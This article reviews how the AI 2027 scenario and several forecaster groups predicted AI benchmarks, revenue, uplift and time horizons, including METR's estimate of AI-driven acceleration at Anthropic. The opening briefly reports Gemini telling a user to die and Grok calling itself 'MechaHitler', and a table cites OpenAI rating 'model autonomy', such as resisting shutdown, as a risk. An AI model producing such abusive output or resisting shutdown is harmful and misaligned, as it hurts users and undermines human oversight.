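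The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Whether this counts against the prediction depends on a footnote that exempts behaviour users provoke. The group couldn't decide how far the exemption applied, because users had prompted only some of what Grok wrote.

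Another reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly right when no AI yet had Agent-1's time horizon. The reader took that horizon from the group's graph to be between a week and a month of work at 80% success. The method does have a gap here, because a grader can find a match for each sentence about Agent-1, such as its skill at hacking or its help with coding, even if no single system is as capable as Agent-1.

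### How the average was taken

The 65% figure is an average, and other reasonable ways of averaging the same predictions give figures from 58% to 84%. The group sorted its predictions into categories, calculated a figure for each category and combined those, which put the pace at 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

A smaller invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose seven predictions about compute each have a multiplier of 0.9, two about benchmarks each have 0.4, and one about uplift has 0.2. The mean over the ten predictions is 0.73 and the median is 0.9. The mean over the three categories is 0.5 and the median is 0.4. The first two figures are higher because seven of the ten predictions are about compute, the category with the highest multiplier.

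Of the 15 individual predictions graded, 7 concerned compute. The group preferred to weight by category because compute is easier to predict than the capabilities it produces. Most of the group's uncertainty about future AI is about how capable a system a given amount of compute will produce, and other measures track capability directly. This reason is sound, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving, since it lowered the scenario's grade. But the 65% figure depends on that choice, and a grader with the same data and a different view of compute could have published 84%.

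Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that even 65% was too generous. It noted that the group itself estimated uplift at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have little direct connection with what AI can do in practice. The complaint is fair for data centres but weaker for benchmarks, since SWE-bench Verified lowered the grade. Second Thoughts also said the group had scored revenue at 80% of the prediction, which doesn't match the February post's comparison of $20 billion with $18 billion. One of the scenario's authors replied that the AI companies' revenue had kept rising and was by then above the prediction.

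### A starting point that moved

Uplift got a very low grade because the group revised its estimate of the starting point. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The group then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. By its revised estimate, uplift at the end of the year was only about as high as it had originally thought uplift was at the start.

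Suppose a forecaster thinks that uplift is 1.3 today and predicts 1.6 by the end of the year. New evidence then suggests that it was 1.1 at the start and has reached 1.3. The multiplier is zero if progress is measured from the original starting point, because uplift is still 1.3. If progress is measured from the corrected starting point, uplift has risen by 0.2 out of a predicted 0.3, and the multiplier is 0.67.

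Replying in the AI Futures Project's comments to a reader who was surprised by the low grade, one author wrote that uplift had made significant progress during 2025 and that the revision "arguably" made the grading unfairly harsh. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that the world really was behind schedule, because it had been further from the scenario's level of uplift than the group had thought, but that "pace" was an awkward word for this. Both points are right. Graders should use the original starting point to measure how far the world has to go and the corrected one to measure how fast it is moving.

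### Two grades for one time horizon

In February, the AI Futures Project gave two grades, 1.04 and 0.66, to AI 2027's prediction for METR's 80% time horizon on coding tasks. The grades differ only because each used a different comparison curve.

In April 2025 the group had a model that produced many possible trajectories for this horizon. To find the one that best matched the scenario, the group picked a central trajectory from those that reach a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder, in March 2027. Compared with that trajectory, the real horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace, after an adjustment for METR's updated set of tasks. But the graph the group had published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster curve. Compared with that curve, the same measurements give 0.66 times the predicted pace. The group added that a curve from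 its newer model would have given a grade in between.

The 0.66 figure is better for holding forecasters to what they told the public, because readers saw the faulty graph and some relied on it. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the model was sound, since the error was in how the graph was drawn. But 1.04 is also more flattering to the forecasters, and it depends on a curve that the group chose from many. Publishing both figures was the right way to handle the mistake.

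The choice of curve matters even more for 2026. In the old model's central trajectory, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. In a trajectory that the group built by hand in the newer model to match the scenario's speed, it reaches about a working year, or 2,000 hours. The second prediction is about 17 times the first, although both are meant to represent the same scenario. A horizon of 200 hours next January would therefore be ahead of the first curve but far behind the second.

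### The grades of summer 2026

The group's estimate rose to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project published a fuller update and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

Part of this rise may have come from changing the list of predictions. The group dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, whose low grade would have pulled an average down. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, and this would make an average over individual predictions lower. It replaced its single grade for uplift with separate estimates for public AI systems and for those that companies use internally, and it left out the compute budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data. Retiring old predictions is reasonable when the aim is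 to measure the current pace of progress. But the move from 65% to 70–90% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the two figures summarise different sets of predictions.

The group was happy with its section on early 2026 and called the one on mid-2026 more of a miss. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects and backing the effort to acquire compute, but it had apparently done neither. Some details from that section were more accurate. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leader, and the gap was about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The group suspected that the true gap was larger. The scenario also had the leading company able to protect itself against major criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by this point, but the group judged that neither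 Anthropic nor OpenAI was there yet.

AI 2027's largest numerical error was about public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey it used to measure this showed no increase. The group thought AI had become much more salient over the year and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. A reader replied that the group's impression came from people who react to AI news, and that the survey was more trustworthy. One author agreed that people with no other evidence should believe the survey.

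A better objection in the same discussion was that the pace shouldn't include salience, because AI systems don't improve faster or slower according to whether the public has noticed them. The author accepted that the group perhaps should have left the category out, which would have raised the grade. Public awareness still matters for judging *AI 2027* as a description of the world, but it shouldn't influence an estimate of when the next AI milestone will arrive.

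### Grading one's own work

The people who wrote the scenario assigned all of these grades. They chose the measures, the starting values and the weights, and they decided whether a loosely worded sentence had come true. A high grade helps their reputation, and it also supports their campaign to slow down AI development, because the scenario ends in disaster. The group gave itself some bad grades and included footnotes that let readers calculate different averages, which is some evidence of good faith but doesn't replace an independent grader.

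*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside check, looked at the predictions for August 2025 and found that nearly all of them had come true by the end of September, about a month late. Five months of predicted progress had taken roughly six, which would be a multiplier of 0.83. The group's own figure for the whole of 2025 is lower, so it does not seem to have graded itself leniently. But the check covered only a few months and, as its author acknowledges, the predictions that were easiest to verify.

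### The claim of being five months ahead

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) makes a claim that seems to contradict the earlier grades. The claim is based almost entirely on one investigation by METR.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose at a fairly steady rate between March 2024 and October 2025, then at 1.9 times that rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress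 on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as buying more chips. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, with a rough estimate of 80%. At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

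The result depends heavily on both numbers. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it described the 80% as very uncertain. Repeating the calculation over that range gives the results below, with 50% as the lowest share that would still round up to "most".

| Total speed-up | AI-driven part if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven part if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
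| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Lifland and colleagues conclude that the scenario doesn't match METR's November figure of 1.7 until five months later, which would be around April 2027. The scenario has an uplift of 1.9 at the end of 2026, but that applies only to research on AI software. METR's figure covers the overall improvement of Anthropic's models, which also depends on growing computing power, and AI assistance barely affects that so far. If software research and compute each contributed half of the progress, to use an invented split, a software uplift of 1.9 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.45. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 would take a software uplift of 2.4.

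They had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November.

### How far to trust METR's estimate

METR listed reasons why 1.9 might be too high, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But 1.9 might be too low as a guide to the coming months if AI takes over more of the research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

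The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot test. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 for its total acceleration, when it released Haiku 5.5. That figure measures a different quantity from the AI-driven 1.7 above, and the match is a coincidence. METR's total was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the old trend had continued with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

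Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it hard to say by how much. He wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

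Outsiders can therefore follow the step from 1.9 to 1.7 but not the reasoning behind the 80%. They have to rely on METR's judgement, and NDTV reports some disagreements within METR's team. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Some critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company when it needs that company's permission to look inside. There's no sign that METR shaded its conclusions to please Anthropic, but a second team with the same access could well have reached a share of 50% instead of 80%, and outsiders couldn't have told which was right.

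The rate of 1.9 is better supported than the share because it comes from a series of scores, but it describes only one company. Naam, a technology writer, suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Their finding makes the 80% look high, but it doesn't contradict METR outright, since METR ruled out only training compute and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

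### Behind and ahead at once

AI progress can be behind a forecast on most indicators but ahead of it on acceleration, because most indicators mainly measure how far AI has come rather than how fast it is improving now. Suppose a scenario has an index of AI capability rising by 10 points in the first year and 14 in the second, but the index actually rises by 5 and then 17. After two years it has gained 22 points instead of 24, so it is still behind the scenario. But it is now gaining 17 points a year against the scenario's 14, and will catch up within a year if both rates hold.

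The grades also cover different things.

| Date of grade | Grade | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About one month behind | An outsider's check of predictions for August 2025 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Quantitative predictions for 2025, by category |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace | A revised list, without some of the older predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | How much AI speeds up overall progress at one company |

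A company's valuation or the public's interest in AI can lag for years without contradicting the November claim. The earlier grades also used mostly public information, while METR saw models that Anthropic had not released. The gap between internal and public models had seemed to be closing. In February, one of the authors agreed with a reader of the AI Futures Project's post that companies now released their best systems soon after building them. But by November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express.

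The difference between levels and rates cannot explain the change in uplift. Uplift was the scenario's weakest item in February, and its pace was still far below the others in August. By November, the closely related AI-driven acceleration had become the only measure on which actual progress was ahead of the scenario. Some of this may be a real and sudden change, but the group had also switched methods. Its earlier grades relied on small trials and surveys of programmers, while its November figure comes from the slope of a benchmark index and METR's judgement about the cause. If the new method had been available in February, the scenario might have had a better grade for uplift, or the November figure might have looked less like a jump. The estimate changed so much when the method did that there is reason to wait for a second measurement before concluding that the scenario is running late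 or early.

### Does real work lag behind the curve?

The most direct challenge to the scenario's numbers is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argued in November 2026 that AI systems can do far less in real research work than benchmarks and scenarios suggest. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often their AI completed tasks of various lengths for their own staff. Naam estimates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used.

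He compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' benchmark scores, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high.

The faulty graph can't explain a gap that large, because even the corrected curve reaches a horizon of about 120 hours at the end of 2026, 450 times as long as 16 minutes. That factor of 450 combines two gaps. Naam's ratio of 33 implies that OpenAI's models have a benchmark-style horizon of about nine hours, and 120 hours is about 14 times that. The factor of 14 is the scenario's forecasting error, because its curve was a prediction about tasks like METR's. The remaining factor of 33 is the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work, and AI 2027 never claimed that the two were the same.

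The factor of 14 probably overstates the error, since it compares a prediction for December with data from October. The factor also varies between companies. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30–40 hours at the same success rate. By that estimate, the corrected curve would be only three or four times too high. Todd extrapolated his figure from benchmark scores and didn't measure performance on tasks that long, so it is inconclusive.

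Naam accepts that some of the 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace at OpenAI was foreseeable. METR's task lengths are based on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about 3 at OpenAI, and from 41 to about 4 at Google. Messier instructions could plausibly explain the rest, since an 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If an AI's success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles, and vague instructions cause an extra 15% of tasks to fail at every length, the 80% horizon halves three times, to an eighth of what it was. Naam tries to adjust for failures of this kind, but he has to assume how many there were.

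Naam's stronger argument is that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict. If real work were harder than benchmarks by a fixed factor, the workplace horizon would double as quickly as METR's, and the scenario's dates would slip by only a few months for each doubling of the gap. A widening gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses benchmark horizons to predict when AI will work unsupervised. However, the evidence so far is only a few months of data from one company. People also tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools improve, so a 15-minute task in October may have been more difficult than one in June, in which case the figures would understate how much the AI had improved.

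Naam's and METR's findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. METR investigated only Anthropic, while Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published any in comparable detail. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, with people in charge, and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor. An assistant that reliably handles 15-minute tasks can speed up research a good deal if someone checks its work and gives it the next task. The scenario requires more than that for 2027, because its AI systems eventually do the research without anyone checking it.

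## How well did survey respondents, superforecasters and experts do?

Most groups of forecasters have underestimated how fast AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenue would grow. The size of the error depended on the group and when it answered. In a survey of people who follow AI closely, the median forecasts for five benchmarks at the end of 2025 were mostly close, but the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts gave low probabilities to test results that AI systems achieved by 2025. An expert panel that began forecasting in 2025 expected AI to score 75% on a hard mathematics test by 2030, but AI had passed that score by September 2026. Forecasters overestimated green energy and public concern over technology.

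### The AI Digest survey and its benchmarks

Binksmith and colleagues kept their survey for 2025 open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and recruited people mainly through X, a newsletter and their own contacts. The 421 respondents were therefore far from representative of AI researchers or the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

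For each question, the organisers described what they were measuring and gave recent results as a starting point.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
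| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.45% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low.

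Some of these outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test people had forecast scores for no longer existed in the same form.

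The starting values also contributed to the errors. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and cut the error from 20 points to 10.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote and found two other reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Many people said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that does well on hacking tasks invites scrutiny.

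On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from too high a baseline. They used o3's reported score of about 72%, which the organisers didn't count, when the best eligible score that December was 62%. Benchmark scores often climb quickly through the middle of the range, so people who thought AI was already at 72% had good reason to expect about 90% a year later.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so Binksmith and his co-authors could compare forecasts made before and after the news. The largest change was on FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2% and OpenAI reported 24% for o3.

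According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the o3 announcement was about 30 points below the eventual outcome of 40.7%, so the typical early respondent expected a score of around 10% at the end of 2025. o3 passed that before 2025 began. The median forecast after the announcement was around 50%, about 10 points too high.

The overall median of 40% therefore looks more impressive than it should, because it lies between forecasts that were far too low and forecasts that were somewhat too high. If the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, the FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its worst.

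Epoch AI concludes that people slightly overreacted to o3, and the analyst who wrote up the results admits to doing the same. In May 2025 the analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level.

But some of the overreaction may be due to a difference in testing. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower scores. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 never scored above about 18.7%. People who answered after the announcement were therefore starting from a figure about 5 points too high, which could explain around half of their 10-point error.

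### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The revenue forecast was the survey's most surprising failure, because the respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. They might have misread the question and predicted revenue for the full year rather than annualised revenue. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell. Confusion can explain some of the error, but probably not most of it.

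An outdated starting value explains more of the error. The $4.7 billion figure was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was a 4.8-fold increase.

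Extrapolating from the revenue figures that respondents saw would have been more accurate than their median forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Two more eight-month periods at that rate give $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate gives $6.3 billion. The total, with nothing added for xAI, is $24.5 billion, which would have been about 19% too low, while the median forecast was 47% too low. The calculation is sensitive to the dates chosen, since OpenAI's revenue had grown only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024.

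They made the opposite error about public concern, overestimating how much it would rise. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and under 0.5% had been giving answers about advancing technology. The median respondent expected 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Some of those who predicted more than 5% thought job losses and worries about AI safety would cause a surge. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number. The AI 2027 team also expected public attention to rise much more than it did, so people who work on AI may assume that others will soon find it as important as they do.

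The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four dangerous capabilities by the end of 2025.

| Risk category | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, such as resisting shutdown or improving itself | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
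| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts for the three resolved questions have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge by, though, and leaving out the weapons question, which has the 0.49 score, lowers the average to 0.14.

Respondents may have focused on the wrong part of the weapons question. OpenAI's high rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give someone with basic training enough help to create a weapon. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to invent new threats, and Epoch AI believes it hasn't. They gave less thought to whether AI could help novices create weapons, which Epoch AI believes GPT-5.2 could do.

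### How wide were the intervals?

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each numerical forecast. For each question, between 35% and 39% of the people who answered gave a valid interval.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
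| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

The respondents were more overconfident about revenue than about benchmark scores. More than four in ten of their revenue intervals missed the outcome, while on three of the benchmarks the intervals contained it more often than good calibration requires. About 77% of all 906 intervals contained the outcome, which looks like good calibration but averages over this difference.

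Even that conclusion is tentative, because the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes. All 111 revenue intervals are scored against the same number, so one exceptional year for AI companies would lower coverage even among careful forecasters. The OSWorld figure may also be based on the outcome that Epoch AI later corrected.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were similarly accurate. On the survey's accuracy scale, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second +0.059. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

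### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to forecast further ahead than the AI Digest respondents, who forecast about a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

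The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
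| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave all four results less than a 50% chance, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. The four questions aren't independent, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models led to all four results. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The evidence that the experts understood AI better is therefore stronger than a single question could provide, but much weaker than 65 to 1.

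When the institute looked at all subjects together, experts answering questions in their own fields lost their advantage and were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

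The superforecasters kept up with the experts partly because they did better on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were far too optimistic. The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

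That makes it hard to call either group better in general. A forecaster who doubts every new technology will do well in fields where most new technologies disappoint, so how good that forecaster looks depends on the tournament's mix of questions. When choosing whose AI forecasts to use, it is better to look at the AI questions separately, though there are few of them here.

In the tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of that sample around the participants' third percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule,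 but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The mechanical rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores were changing fast, so a rule that predicts no change would have done badly on them. So the result doesn't rule out that people can beat a baseline when they forecast AI.

### The expert panel and its first results

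The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The researchers chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, has responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

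Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI has already overtaken some of them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd isn't a neutral grader, because he is a member of the panel and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he lists his own misses, and the institute's figures confirm some of his main examples.

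FrontierMath is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating progress. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. Todd reports that AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most of the panel's but still far too low.

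He blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. A jump from 2% to 4% on such a test may take about as much progress as a jump from 10% to 20%. Someone who equates the first jump with one from 10% to 12% will expect scores to rise too slowly once they are above the very low end of the scale.

The panel also underestimated time horizons. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast before the survey had closed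 and came close to the other two groups' medians with more than seven months of the year left.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was a reasonable guess for someone who expected progress to slow down, but respondents again started from a value that was about to go out of date. A model twice as capable by this measure already existed but was not yet on METR's chart. Todd predicted about 6 hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

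### Two scores for one coding test

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025 that asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The question covered only the problems that the benchmark classes as hard. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

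A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this test is small. It had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's 14% corresponds to about two problems. If the 15 problems are a fair sample of hard ones, a system that solves five of them could have a true success rate of roughly 15% to 60%. The forecast for 2026 was too low under the question's rules, but the result doesn't show that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

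Todd gives the score as 53% by the end of 2025 and compares it with the panel's forecasts. He does not give the difficulty level of the problems or the quarter they came from. Eight out of 15 is 53%, so he may be using a result on another set of hard problems. The number may also come from the benchmark's release, when the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. The 33% figure is safer to use because the institute ties it to its own question. The forecast for 2026 was wrong with either figure, though 53% would make the error much larger.

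### Work, revenue and a famous mathematics problem

A grade can depend heavily on the starting value, as it does for LEAP's question about AI at work. The institute asked what share of US working hours people would spend with help from generative AI. Todd reports that most panellists expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%, which looks like another underestimate.

The organisers had told respondents that the share was 2% in November 2024, so the panellists' forecast implied that it would double. Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version of the same research put the November 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 4.1% is right and both figures measure the same thing, the share grew by about 40%, which means the panel overestimated the growth of AI use even though it underestimated the level.

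The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd cites Epoch AI data showing that they had reached $100 billion by July. His own median forecast was $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of the year, and he thinks this may turn out to be his one overestimate.

The biggest miss may be in mathematics, if mathematicians confirm the result. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by 2025. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about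 2054.

Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the researchers' median date was almost three decades too late. The LEAP forecast would look better, because it was a 60% chance of a solution at any time before 2040, which would score 0.16 on the Brier scale. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, would be a much worse miss.

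Early results like these make the panel look more pessimistic than its full record might, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. Some of the panel's long-range forecasts about jobs, electricity or drug discovery may still prove too high. The shorter-range forecasts are better evidence for now, and most of those that Todd graded were also too low.

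### Does the choice of respondents explain the errors?

For test scores, it explains a good deal. In 2022, experts gave AI's successes a higher probability than superforecasters did, and LEAP's experts predicted higher FrontierMath scores than the public did. The AI Digest respondents were more optimistic still, with a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. LEAP's panellists forecast more than half a year later, with more evidence, yet most expected less than Todd's 32% at the end of 2026.

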